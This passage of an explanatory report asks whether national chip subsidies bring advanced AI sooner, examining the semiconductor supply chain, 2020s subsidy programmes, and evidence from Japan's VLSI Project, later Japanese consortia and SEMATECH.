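# Do national chip subsidies bring advanced AI sooner?

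## What do chip subsidies pay for, and how could they affect AI progress?

Chip subsidies are public money for companies and laboratories that make or research semiconductors, the pieces of silicon that process and store data in nearly every electronic device. Governments have supported the industry since its early decades. In the 2020s they sharply increased their support through large programmes of grants, tax credits, loans and share purchases, which became known as chips acts after the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

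Over the same years, advanced AI came to depend on very large numbers of the most advanced chips. Subsidies could therefore bring advanced AI sooner if they lead to better chips or more of them. They would have little effect on when it arrives if they mainly change the country where companies make the same chips.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Engineers design it by laying out billions of transistors, which are tiny switches, using software mostly from three companies: Cadence and Synopsys in the United States and Siemens EDA, a German firm. The design has to suit a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology labeled with a nominal size such as 3 nm or 2 nm, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Design costs rise steeply with each new node. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing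 Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives estimates of more than $540 million for a complex 5 nm chip and more than $725 million for one at 2 nm.

Nvidia and most other chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. In the foundry's fab, or chip factory, machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, etch it, add new material and repeat the cycle to build up layers. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, according to *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, a survey of the industry by Bown and Wang (2024). They report that TSMC of Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's chips below 10 nm at the start of the decade, and Samsung of South Korea made the other 8 percent. Both firms rely on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet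 (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment.

A fast processor needs data delivered quickly, so memory makers stack memory chips to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies (the individual chips cut from the wafer) and the HBM into one unit. TSMC does much of this for AI chips, and specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also offer it. Finally, server makers mount the finished chips on boards, and cloud companies and AI developers install thousands of them in data centres with the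 power, cooling and networking they need.

The United States leads in chip design, design software and much of the chipmaking equipment, while East Asia does most of the manufacturing. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). China makes older chips in high volume, but in 2024 Bown and Wang judged that Chinese firms led no stage of the supply chain and that SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, was several years behind TSMC.

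### What developers do with the chips

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train, run and experiment with AI models. Training means adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, step by step, until the model performs well. The compute that a training run takes is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

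Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 chips like this would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. A better process node makes each chip faster or reduces the electricity each operation uses, and a new fab can increase the number of chips.

Developers also need compute to run trained models, and a model that has more compute to reason with, or that runs as many copies at once, can often solve harder problems. Research uses compute too, because developers usually have to test new ideas for improving a model in trial training runs. Progress also depends on better algorithms and data, which get more capability from the same hardware, so 10 percent more compute does not mean 10 percent faster progress.

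### How governments deliver the money

Research grants pay for work that a company might neglect because rivals would share the benefits. In a research consortium, competing firms share the research itself, often with public money. Classic examples are Japan's VLSI Project of 1976–79 and SEMATECH, which 14 US firms formed in the late 1980s. The US government planned another this decade, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Department of Commerce awarded a nonprofit, Natcast, $7.4 billion to run it, then cancelled the award in August 2025. In all, Commerce has cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress set aside for chip research, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The department has since made new awards, including $150 million to xLight, a company developing a different light source for EUV machines. In July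 2026 it signed letters of intent for up to $874 million more (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026).

Construction grants cover part of the cost of a fab, usually in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. Samsung's US grant of about $4.7 billion is 12.8 percent of the $37 billion it planned to spend in Texas. Any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim an investment tax credit, and the US credit has no cap on the total. Congress set it at 25 percent of qualifying investment and later raised it to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. At the 35 percent rate, a $20 billion fab whose costs all qualified would receive $7 billion, nearly three times what a grant at Samsung's rate would provide.

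Because the credit is open-ended, its total cost is hard to predict. CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion* reports that in 2022 the Congressional Budget Office forecast a cost of $24.3 billion. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against corporate subsidies, expected $40–50 billion. Both estimates used the old rate of 25 percent. The US Treasury's *Mandatory Funding Levels FY 2027 BIB*, a budget table, shows the direct-spending part of the credit rising from $2.24 billion to $3.66 billion and then $4.69 billion in successive years. The law closes the credit to projects that start construction after 2026. In August 2026, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee from both parties called for an extension, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*.

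The subsidy in a cheap loan is the interest the company saves. A $1 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate is worth $20 million a year to the borrower, a small fraction of the headline figure. Equity stakes are harder to value, because a government that buys shares subsidises the company only to the extent that it pays more, or accepts a lower return, than a private investor would. China's main national chip fund buys shares in this way, and in August 2025 the US government converted Intel's grants into a 9.9 percent stake, worth $8.9 billion at the time, and released the company from its remaining construction milestones. Some governments have founded chipmakers themselves. Taiwan's founded TSMC in 1987 and put $100 million towards its first foundry.

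### The programmes of the 2020s

The table lists the main programmes. The US figures come from GAO. The older figures for China, Japan, South Korea and India come from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough attempt so far to measure support across countries. The European figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, and the figure for India's newest programme comes from Evertiq's *India approves $13.3 billion for fresh semiconductor push* (2026). The remaining figures are from the governments' own announcements in 2024 and 2025, in approximate dollars.

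| Jurisdiction | Programme | Size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $39bn for factories, $11bn for research | Excludes the tax credit; $13.1bn of the factory money paid out by April 2026 |
| China | National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund" (from 2014) | $47bn, plus about $47bn for a third phase (2024) | Equity investment; excludes the provinces |
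| Japan | Three packages (2020–21); chip and AI plan (2024) | $14.9bn; about $65bn | The later plan runs to fiscal 2030 and covers AI as well as chips |
| South Korea | Korean New Deal (2021); chip support package (2025) | $72bn; about $23bn | The later package consists largely of loans |
| European Union | European Chips Act (2023) | Over €33bn | Public and private investment combined, in projects with approved state aid |
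| India | Chip and display programme (2021); new programme (2026) | $17.5bn; $13.3bn | The 2021 figure includes $7.5bn from broader electronics schemes |

These rows do not add up to a meaningful world total. They mix grants with loans, public money with private, and plans with payments.

Only part of the money goes to the kinds of chips that AI needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59 percent of the US awards made by January 2025 went to projects for leading-edge logic chips, the class that includes AI processors, and about 20 percent went to leading-edge memory. Some later awards went to projects outside chipmaking, such as the $277 million and $1.3 billion loan that USA Rare Earth received for mining, metals and magnets. India's 2026 programme also covers the machines, chemicals and gases that chipmakers use. *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a European Parliament briefing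 on the proposed revision of the EU's 2023 act, criticises the original for concentrating on giant factories and neglecting advanced design and packaging. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a US shift from subsidising foundries to supporting everything that goes into AI compute.

### Is China's support exceptional?

South Korea has supported its chip industry more heavily than China has relative to the size of its economy, with $51 of support per $1,000 of GDP against China's $42. These figures come from Goldberg and colleagues, who used software to find industrial policies in a database of trade measures, then checked each one by hand and recorded its monetary value where they could. They found 58 chip policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. The comparison is relevant to policymakers in Washington and Brussels, who often justify their own programmes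 by pointing to the scale of China's.

Those ratios are thirteen years of support divided by one average year of GDP. Spread evenly over the thirteen years, the support comes to roughly 0.4 percent of GDP a year for South Korea and 0.3 percent for China. China's support is far larger in dollars, at about $500 billion ($42 per $1,000 of a $12 trillion economy).

The South Korean figure comes almost entirely from one announcement, the $72 billion Korean New Deal. Comparing China with the United States instead is less flattering to China. The US act's $39 billion is only about $2 per $1,000 of average US GDP over the same period. Adding the research money and the original estimate of the tax credit brings it to about $4.

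The Chinese total is also the least reliable number in the study, as Goldberg and colleagues warn. Provinces design and pay for much of China's chip policy, and national documents rarely give an amount. The researchers filled the gap with figures that JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm, gave the *Financial Times*. They could not find out how the firm made its estimates or whether these already included the Big Fund. For all countries, the study counts announced budgets, which can differ from what governments eventually pay, and includes loans and equity at full value.

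A second method infers subsidies from prices rather than policy documents. Goldberg and colleagues used survey data on the prices that chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019 to estimate each country's production costs. They treated any cost advantage that remained after allowing for wages, technology and quality as subsidy. By this measure, costs in China were 6.3 percent below Taiwan's, compared with 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in South Korea and 4.3 percent in the US. But the estimates also include any other advantage the model doesn't account for, and they should mostly exclude grants for building fabs, which lower fixed costs rather than the cost of each extra wafer. The data also end before the spending surge of the 2020s.

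Company accounts give a different impression. Bown and Wang cite a 2019 OECD study in which government support to SMIC and another Chinese firm, Tsinghua Unigroup, exceeded 30 percent of annual revenue over five years. Goldberg and colleagues object that the OECD judged state investments by yearly profit, and so would count a normal new fab as subsidised during its early, loss-making years. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the 30 percent would still count as subsidy under a better test. On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the finding, that China is not the only heavy subsidiser and that South Korea may subsidise as much relative to its size. The evidence is too thin to show that China's subsidies are ordinary.

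### From a subsidy to an AI model

A subsidy brings advanced AI sooner only if four things happen. First, chipmakers must improve their technology or build capacity that they would otherwise have built later or not at all. Second, that change must benefit AI chips in particular. Extra wafers can go into phones or cars, and the number of finished AI chips is limited by whichever is scarcest of processors, HBM and packaging. Third, leading AI developers must get the additional chips, for which they compete with other buyers, and have the data centres and electricity to run them. Fourth, the added compute must lead to capabilities that would otherwise have come later.

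An increase at one step of the supply chain can lead to a smaller increase at the next. Suppose a subsidy raises world output of leading-edge wafers by 4 percent, but other shortages limit the rise in finished AI chips to 2 percent. If leading developers get their usual share, their supply of new chips also rises by 2 percent.

The first link depends on which of three effects a subsidy has. It can move the technology frontier, meaning the most advanced manufacturing in volume production anywhere in the world. A research grant that brings a new process node forward by a year would do this, and every later chip could benefit as the knowledge spreads. A subsidy can also expand output at the existing frontier, which makes chips more plentiful and perhaps cheaper. Or it can cause relocation, a change in where companies make chips that leaves world output and technology the same. A government may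 want relocation. Of the 58 policies that Goldberg and colleagues collected, ten had resilience to supply disruptions as a stated goal and six had national security, and a fab that moves from Taiwan to Arizona can serve both goals even if the world's chip supply doesn't grow.

Additionality is the part of a subsidised investment or research effort that would not have happened without the subsidy. For example, a foundry might plan to add capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, all in Taiwan. If the US government offers it $5 billion, it might build a fab in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month and trim its Taiwanese expansion to 35,000. Arizona would gain 20,000 wafers a month, but the world would gain only 5,000, because the foundry would have made the other 15,000 in Taiwan anyway. The fab would be wholly additional for the US but only a quarter additional for the world, and AI timelines (forecasts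 of when AI will reach a given level of capability) depend on the world figure.

Subsidies could even reduce the world's chip output. In 2020 the US industry's trade association estimated that a fab costs 30 percent more to run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The association had an interest in a high estimate, but if a gap of roughly that size exists and the subsidy doesn't cover it, the same private budget buys fewer wafers. If the subsidy only brings a fab forward by two years, the gain is two years of that fab's output.

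GAO found that one criterion for US subsidies to materials and equipment projects is how far the incentives are necessary "to make the project viable in the U.S." A project that would otherwise have gone ahead in Taiwan would easily meet this criterion. GAO lists no such criterion for chip factories.

### What kind of evidence bears on each link

Histories and statistical studies of research consortia can show whether public money improved chip technology. The best-known cases date from the 1970s to the 1990s, long before AI chips existed, so they are evidence only about the start of the chain. Judging whether subsidies add capacity requires data on construction, investment and hiring, and a credible account of what companies would have done without the money. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because, as Bown and Wang point out, many companies began building well before the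 first US award, expecting federal funding.

Researchers can use prices to test whether more production makes chips cheaper. Goldberg and colleagues base their estimates on a price survey that covers about a fifth of the wafers fabless companies buy. They left out memory chips, so their results cannot settle anything about HBM. Testing whether extra wafers become extra AI chips requires data on the output of HBM makers and packaging plants, and on who buys the finished product. AI researchers study how compute affects capability by measuring how models improve as training runs grow.

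Economists who study the chip industry generally don't estimate how chip production affects AI progress, and AI forecasters often take the supply of chips as given. Estimating a subsidy's effect on AI timelines therefore means multiplying estimates from both fields. If the first estimate overstates additionality, meaning how much the subsidy adds to what companies would have built anyway, every result calculated from it will be too high as well.

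## Did Japan's joint research projects advance chip technology?

In the VLSI Project, a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five electronics companies worked out how to make denser chips. VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, which means putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip. By the late 1980s Japanese companies sold about half the world's chips, and the United States and Europe had responded by setting up consortia, including SEMATECH. If the project caused Japan's rise, that would be strong evidence that public research money can change who makes the best chips, and perhaps how good the best chips are.

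### How the VLSI Project worked

In 1975 a senior member of NTT, Japan's state-owned telephone company, visited IBM in the United States and saw what looked like a one-megabit chip, able to hold about a million bits. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 1990) describes how news spread through Japan that IBM would build its next series of computers, codenamed Future System, around such chips. Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor who had called for joint research in a December 1974 report, recalled that Japan was only starting to make memory chips that held a thousand bits. He saw no way to close the gap without a national project, according to *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* (Shimura, 2016). IBM never brought Future System to market, but fear of it was enough to get the project started. The government was also about to open Japan's computer market fully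 to foreign companies, in April 1976.

The project's five members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to protect Japan's makers of large general-purpose computers, and these were the only five, although Toshiba had already suspended production. The project excluded Sharp and Matsushita, which were strong in consumer electronics. Canon and Nikon sold equipment and services to the project but had no right to see the research results (Sigurdson, 2004, *VLSI Revisited*).

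About 100 researchers from the five firms and a government laboratory worked full time in a building rented from NEC. To stop NEC from gaining an advantage, the organisers gave the laboratory its own entrance and dining room. Its director, Yasuo Tarui, chose problems that were "fundamental and common" to all the firms, mainly how to print finer patterns and grow better silicon crystals (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*). Rivals could study these together without revealing their next products. Two other laboratories, each serving a smaller group of firms, worked on chip design and devices (CSIS, *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*).

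The government paid about ¥29–30 billion, but accounts differ on how much private money to count. Sigurdson says the firms matched MITI's ¥30 billion, which makes the public share half. Shimura gives a total of about ¥70 billion over four years, of which the government paid ¥29 billion, or 41 percent. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, counts ¥130 billion over 1975–85 and a public share of 22 percent, which also comes to about ¥29 billion. At the exchange rate Sakakibara uses, ¥29 billion was roughly $130 million.

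Engineers kept improving optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, and it remained the standard method of mass production. The planners had expected that light would soon be too coarse and that chipmakers would need to draw circuits with electron beams instead. CSIS credits the project's electron-beam work with paving the way for Japan's dominance, but this is hard to reconcile with the continued use of light.

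The project's more important contribution was probably to steppers, machines that project a circuit pattern onto one small area of a wafer, move the wafer and repeat. Until the early 1980s an American company, GCA, had about 90 percent of the world market. Nikon introduced a stepper in 1980 and Canon did in 1983, and together they came close to dominating the market. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, regards the new lithography equipment as the key to Japanese chipmakers' competitiveness in this period.

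### Did it cause Japan's lead in memory chips?

At one point in the 1980s, Japanese firms supplied about 90 percent of the world's 256-kilobit DRAM chips. According to Sigurdson, Japan had 53 percent of the world chip market in 1989 and the United States had 37 percent. The timing and the type of chip fit the claim that the project was responsible. DRAM chips from different makers met the same specification, so customers chose by price and reliability. Both depended on manufacturing, which the joint laboratory studied.

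The money was also large enough to matter. Sigurdson estimates that the project increased research funds by about ¥20 billion in 1976 and 1977, and that the increase in its early years equaled 3–4 percent of the companies' chip sales.

But Fransman concludes that Japanese producers had already considerably narrowed the technology gap with the world leaders by 1976, partly because of earlier government policies. In 1971, for example, the government organised six computer makers, including all five future VLSI members, into three groups, and from 1972 it paid them to develop machines that could compete with IBM's. According to Shimamoto's *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (2021), it budgeted ¥34.1 billion for the first three years, slightly more than it later gave the VLSI Project. Some of the improvement after 1976 may therefore have come from the earlier programme.

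Callon's *Divided Sun* is harsher about MITI's high-technology consortia, calling them "neither cooperative nor successful". Of its four cases, only the VLSI Project was arguably even a partial success, which Callon attributes to MITI offering large subsidies when the firms were short of money and afraid of IBM. *Questioning Japan's Miracle*, MIT Technology Review's 1997 review of the book, retells a story from another of the four, a supercomputer project. Engineers from NEC and Hitachi who came to work at a Fujitsu research centre were not allowed to take the bus from the station in case they overheard Fujitsu's secrets.

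Some company insiders gave a similar account of the VLSI Project itself. They thought it helped only the equipment makers and that the firms took part because the government was offering money. They also said that the researchers had little support from their companies' business departments and that the project neglected software, microprocessors and other logic chips. Sigurdson reports these complaints but believes the project gave the industry a tremendous boost.

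The most obvious rival explanation for Japan's success is NTT's own chip research, which was already under way when MITI's project began. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) notes that observers later credited the two programmes jointly with helping Japan catch up. No one has convincingly separated their effects.

Private investment was another cause. Japan's chipmakers were divisions of large electrical companies, which used income from other businesses to keep building chip factories until the early 1990s. American chipmakers complained that their Japanese rivals could borrow more cheaply. If so, that would help explain why Japan built so much capacity, which a research project could not have paid for. Japanese factories were also good at quality control, so a larger share of the chips on each wafer worked.

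Comparing the five members with the firms left out would not show how much the project helped, because MITI chose the members for being computer makers and they differed from the other firms from the start. The project was probably one of several causes that helped Japan catch up sooner, especially in lithography.

In its early years, the project mostly brought existing technology to Japan. By one estimate that Sigurdson cites, its members spent between a quarter and a third of its funds on advanced American equipment. Japan's industry was later the most advanced in the world, from about 1984 to 1990. Without the project, American firms would still have improved memory chips, though nobody knows how much more slowly. Intel and others abandoned DRAM under Japanese competition, so part of Japan's gain was business that moved there from other countries. Nikon and Canon gave chipmakers more choice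 of steppers, and that competition probably led to better machines for everyone. This is the strongest reason to think the project helped the world's technology as well as Japan's, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### The consortia of the 1990s and 2000s

MITI did not follow the project with a second stage. American trade officials were complaining about unfair subsidies, and the success of optical lithography had made a radical new technology less urgent. Japanese chipmakers did almost no joint research in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s they were losing ground to American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies and returned to research consortia.

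| Consortium or project | Period | Organisers and funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selete | From 1996 | Ten Japanese chipmakers at first; about $100m a year, with no public money | Testing equipment for larger, 300 mm wafers; later, new manufacturing processes |
| ASET | From 1996 | Industry association; almost $370m from the government in five years | Lithography and other basic manufacturing research |
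| Asuka | 2001–05 | Selete and STARC, a body linking universities and industry | Processes and design for chips at about 100–70 nm |
| MIRAI | From 2001, for seven years | ASET and a national laboratory | New materials for chips at 45 nm and beyond |

The funding figures come from consortium managers' talks at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Current Japanese Partnerships*. By the time of the workshop, some of ASET's technology was already in commercial products. Selete's own clients gave it mixed reviews. Almost 80 percent of managers found its overall performance acceptable in 1999, but only 8 percent of the engineers who assessed its technical programmes approved of the work on drawing circuits directly with electron beams.

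ASET's first phase produced 246 patent applications and 1,288 technical disclosures. Fujimura, an academic who interviewed engineers at Selete, considers the research satisfactory and asks why the industry appreciated it so little. He attributes this to changes in chipmaking. During the VLSI Project, the lithography machine almost alone determined how small a pattern could be, so researchers could improve the machine without worrying much about the rest of the process. By the 1990s each step affected the others, and improving one required knowledge of materials, equipment and the finished transistor.

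The new consortia split up this knowledge. MIRAI, for example, was responsible for choosing new insulating materials for transistors, and Selete for building transistors with them. But the best material and the best transistor structure depend on each other. The two groups worked in the same building, yet their researchers learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences, and they ended up duplicating much of each other's research.

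The companies also had good reasons to hold back. Most ran their own development programmes alongside the shared ones. One Selete engineer told Fujimura in 2003 that the top companies were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own failed. This fits Callon's view of why the VLSI firms were willing to cooperate. In the 1970s their common rival was IBM, but by the 1990s they were competing mainly with one another.

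Relations with suppliers were also poor. Chipmakers were used to telling equipment and materials companies what to make, and gave these companies no part in running Selete. In 2003 a group of materials companies set up a separate consortium. When Fujimura was writing, Japanese materials makers had about 70 percent of their world market, while Japanese chipmakers had 27 percent of theirs, so the chipmakers were failing to work closely with their most successful suppliers. Fujimura contrasts this with IMEC, a research centre in Belgium, where an equipment maker can test a new machine in a private laboratory while IMEC's staff carry out all the other steps on the same wafer. The equipment maker gets realistic results without showing the machine to competitors.

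Japan's falling market share is weak evidence against the consortia, because the companies founded them in response to the decline and other things also hurt Japanese chipmakers. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States set minimum prices for Japanese chips sold there and sought a larger foreign share of Japan's market. Later, specialised chip designers and foundries outcompeted companies that did both, and a recession left Japanese firms with less to invest. Japan might have done even worse without the consortia. Fujimura's account of duplicated research and withheld knowledge is better evidence, because it describes failures inside the consortia. It suggests that public money buys less progress when the companies with the most useful knowledge have reasons not to share it.

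### What happened across many consortia

The economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied Japanese consortia in many industries, so their results are more general than a single case history but less specific to chips. Semiconductors and computers accounted for only 28 of the 195 projects in one of their samples.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, first looked at whether joining a consortium led a company to spend more on research or to get more from what it spent. They reported that frequent participation did both, with each additional consortium raising a firm's research spending by about 2 percent. However, the spending effect almost disappears in a stricter test in their *Supplemental Materials* (1998), which compares each firm only with itself over time and allows for trends common to all firms. In the same kind of test, each additional consortium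 was still associated with about 2 percent more US patents for a given research budget, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

Sakakibara found a larger effect on spending in a study covering 1969 to 1994. It followed 155 companies before and after they joined their first consortium and compared them with 112 companies from the same industries that had not joined one. Joining an average consortium raised a company's research spending by 10–13 percent, but the effect depended heavily on the mix of members. When all the members came from one industry, spending fell by about 34 percent, apparently because companies shared costs they would otherwise have paid alone. In the most diverse consortia, spending rose by about 38 percent, which Sakakibara attributes to companies investing more to learn from unfamiliar partners. These are very large changes for one project to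 make to a company's entire research budget, so other developments at the companies may explain part of them.

The VLSI Project's members were all computer makers. If they followed the same pattern, some of the public money may have paid for research they would have funded themselves. The subsidy would then have produced less additional research, but the project could still have been useful because sharing work can produce the same knowledge for less money.

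A later study concentrated on results. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, gathered data on nearly every government-sponsored consortium that Japanese companies formed between 1980 and 1992, and could match about 145 of them to company records. With help from the Japanese Patent Office, they identified the kinds of patent that each consortium's research should lead to. They then counted the members' patents of those kinds before, during and after the project, and did the same for similar companies outside it. The basic calculation was:

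estimated effect = change in members' patents − change in non-members' patents

The subtraction matters because governments tend to support fields that are already growing. For instance, if members' patents rose by 15 percent and non-members' by 10 percent, only the difference of about 5 percent could be due to the consortium.

Strong research companies are more likely to join consortia, which can still distort the comparison between members and non-members. In the study's simpler estimates, members' patenting pulled ahead of non-members' by about 60 percent in the year a consortium began, even after allowing for how much each firm had patented before. Joint research is unlikely to have produced so many inventions so quickly, so much of that gap probably reflects which companies joined and what they were already working on. In the strictest estimate, which accounts for lasting differences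 between companies and between projects, the gain shrinks to about 5 percent, measured in US patents. This estimate is the most credible, though it could still be too high if companies joined just as their own research was about to succeed.

The timing of the patents also showed companies protecting their own interests. Members' lead over non-members in patenting shrank in the later years of a typical project and widened again after it ended. Many consortia had to own any patents that came directly from their research, so members had a reason to wait and file in their own names.

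Consortia benefited most clearly from bringing together companies with similar technical expertise, which the researchers measured by comparing the fields in which the companies held patents. Consortia also did better when they concentrated on basic research. Direct competition between members' products seemed to reduce the benefits, but this result was less reliable. A central laboratory and tighter management made no clear difference. Bigger budgets had little measurable effect either, but the researchers had to guess how each budget was divided between members and years, and errors in those guesses can hide a real effect.

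Similar expertise was associated with more patents, while Sakakibara found that more diverse membership was associated with higher spending. Both can be true because a company may need to spend heavily to understand an unfamiliar partner without producing more inventions.

The VLSI Project had two of the favourable features, because its members had similar expertise and its laboratory avoided work close to products. Selete was developing processes for the next generation of chips, where its members were direct rivals. The statistics are consistent with Fujimura's explanation of why the VLSI Project worked better, but they can't confirm it, because the patent data begin after that project ended.

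Studies of other technologies have found results of similar size. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) cites research showing that Japanese robot makers' research productivity rose by 13 percent after they took part in joint projects with the government. However, patents are an imperfect measure of progress, since ASET produced many patents but had limited influence.

For AI, what matters is how much sooner better chips arrive. Suppose a consortium made research 5 percent more productive at every leading chipmaker, and that patents tracked real technical progress. Both assumptions are generous. A process node that would have taken two years to develop would be ready about five weeks early. If the same gain recurred over five successive nodes, the fifth would arrive about six months early.

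## Did SEMATECH speed up chip progress?

The VLSI Project helped persuade American chipmakers to form their own consortium. SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, started in 1987 with 14 US members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The US Department of Defense paid about half of its roughly $200 million annual budget. American companies regained much of their lost market share over the following decade, and many people in the industry partly credit SEMATECH. Some also claim that SEMATECH helped chipmakers around the world introduce new process nodes every two years instead of every three, a larger claim with more bearing on AI.

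### From shared production lines to better equipment

By the late 1980s, American chip factories were well behind Japanese ones. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American plants got 80–90 percent of their wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent. He said Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same machines. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of US chipmakers could threaten national security. Congress then allowed the Pentagon to match the companies' contributions to SEMATECH, up to $100 million a year.

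*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured big companies. A firm with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent, and a firm with sales of $3 billion 0.5 percent. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for periods of six months to two and a half years. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

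The founders planned to run two production lines, one for DRAM chips with technology from IBM and one for a faster type of memory with technology from AT&T. The plan went badly. Some members expected SEMATECH to give them the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing methods. The staff also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Ham and colleagues add that members did not want to show one another their manufacturing processes, because they competed on those processes.

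SEMATECH therefore turned to the companies that supplied its members with machines and materials. Many American equipment makers were small firms with a single product. SEMATECH helped them make their machines more reliable, taught them quality control and explained what chipmakers needed. In 1991 about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million in 1989. All the members bought equipment, so they could all benefit without giving away their own methods. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH was giving grants to suppliers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

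The change also allowed the benefits to spread further. At first, an equipment maker helped by SEMATECH had to wait a year before selling the resulting machine to non-members. SEMATECH dropped this rule in late 1991, although members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else. Equipment makers could also sell to foreign chipmakers, so a better machine could improve chip production worldwide.

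Public funding ended in fiscal 1996, after the government had paid about $850 million. Moore said that the industry decided not to ask for more, to the surprise of officials in Washington. Ham and colleagues also point to Congress's growing scepticism about aid to particular industries. SEMATECH then carried on with private money, so its members evidently thought the work was worth paying for. Its budget was about $160 million a year in 1997 and 1998, more than the roughly $100 million a year that members had paid alongside the subsidy, though some of the later money came from foreign companies.

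Clark McFadden, who chaired the symposium panel, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, agreed that federal money was important in getting SEMATECH started, but asked whether a shorter grant or a loan would have worked as well.

### Did members do more research or less?

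Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. The "commitment" hypothesis is that membership makes companies do research they would otherwise neglect because rivals would share the benefits. If so, members' total research spending, including their dues, should rise by up to 1 percent of sales. The "sharing" hypothesis is that members do together what each would have done separately, so their total spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argue that only the commitment hypothesis would justify a subsidy, because companies have good reason to share costs without one.

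Their model of sharing is simple:

useful research = a member's own research + θ × SEMATECH's research

Here θ is the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research, compared with a dollar of the member's own research. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government matches the total. SEMATECH's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH's research is worth 2.8 percent of sales to each member, so each can cut its own research by that amount. After paying its dues, the member saves 1.8 percent of sales and has as much useful research as before.

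Irwin and Klenow collected the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 US companies whose main business was semiconductors. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members, because companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard mainly sold other things. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

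Some of that difference could come from new companies with unusually large research budgets joining the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome:

research ÷ sales = SEMATECH effect + k × last year's research ÷ sales + company effect + year effect + age effect

The company effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the year effect accounts for industry-wide booms and slumps. The age effect is included because young firms often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. The previous year's figure is included because companies change their research budgets slowly. The SEMATECH effect is the remaining change in members' spending, relative to non-members', in the years when they belonged to the consortium.

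Published estimates of SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending range from −1.0 to −1.8 percent of sales. Irwin and Klenow used −1.4 percent to estimate the effect in dollars. The members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991 and, by this estimate, would have spent $2.5 billion without SEMATECH, a cut of about $300 million, or 12 percent. For the whole sample, including non-members, the cut was 9 percent.

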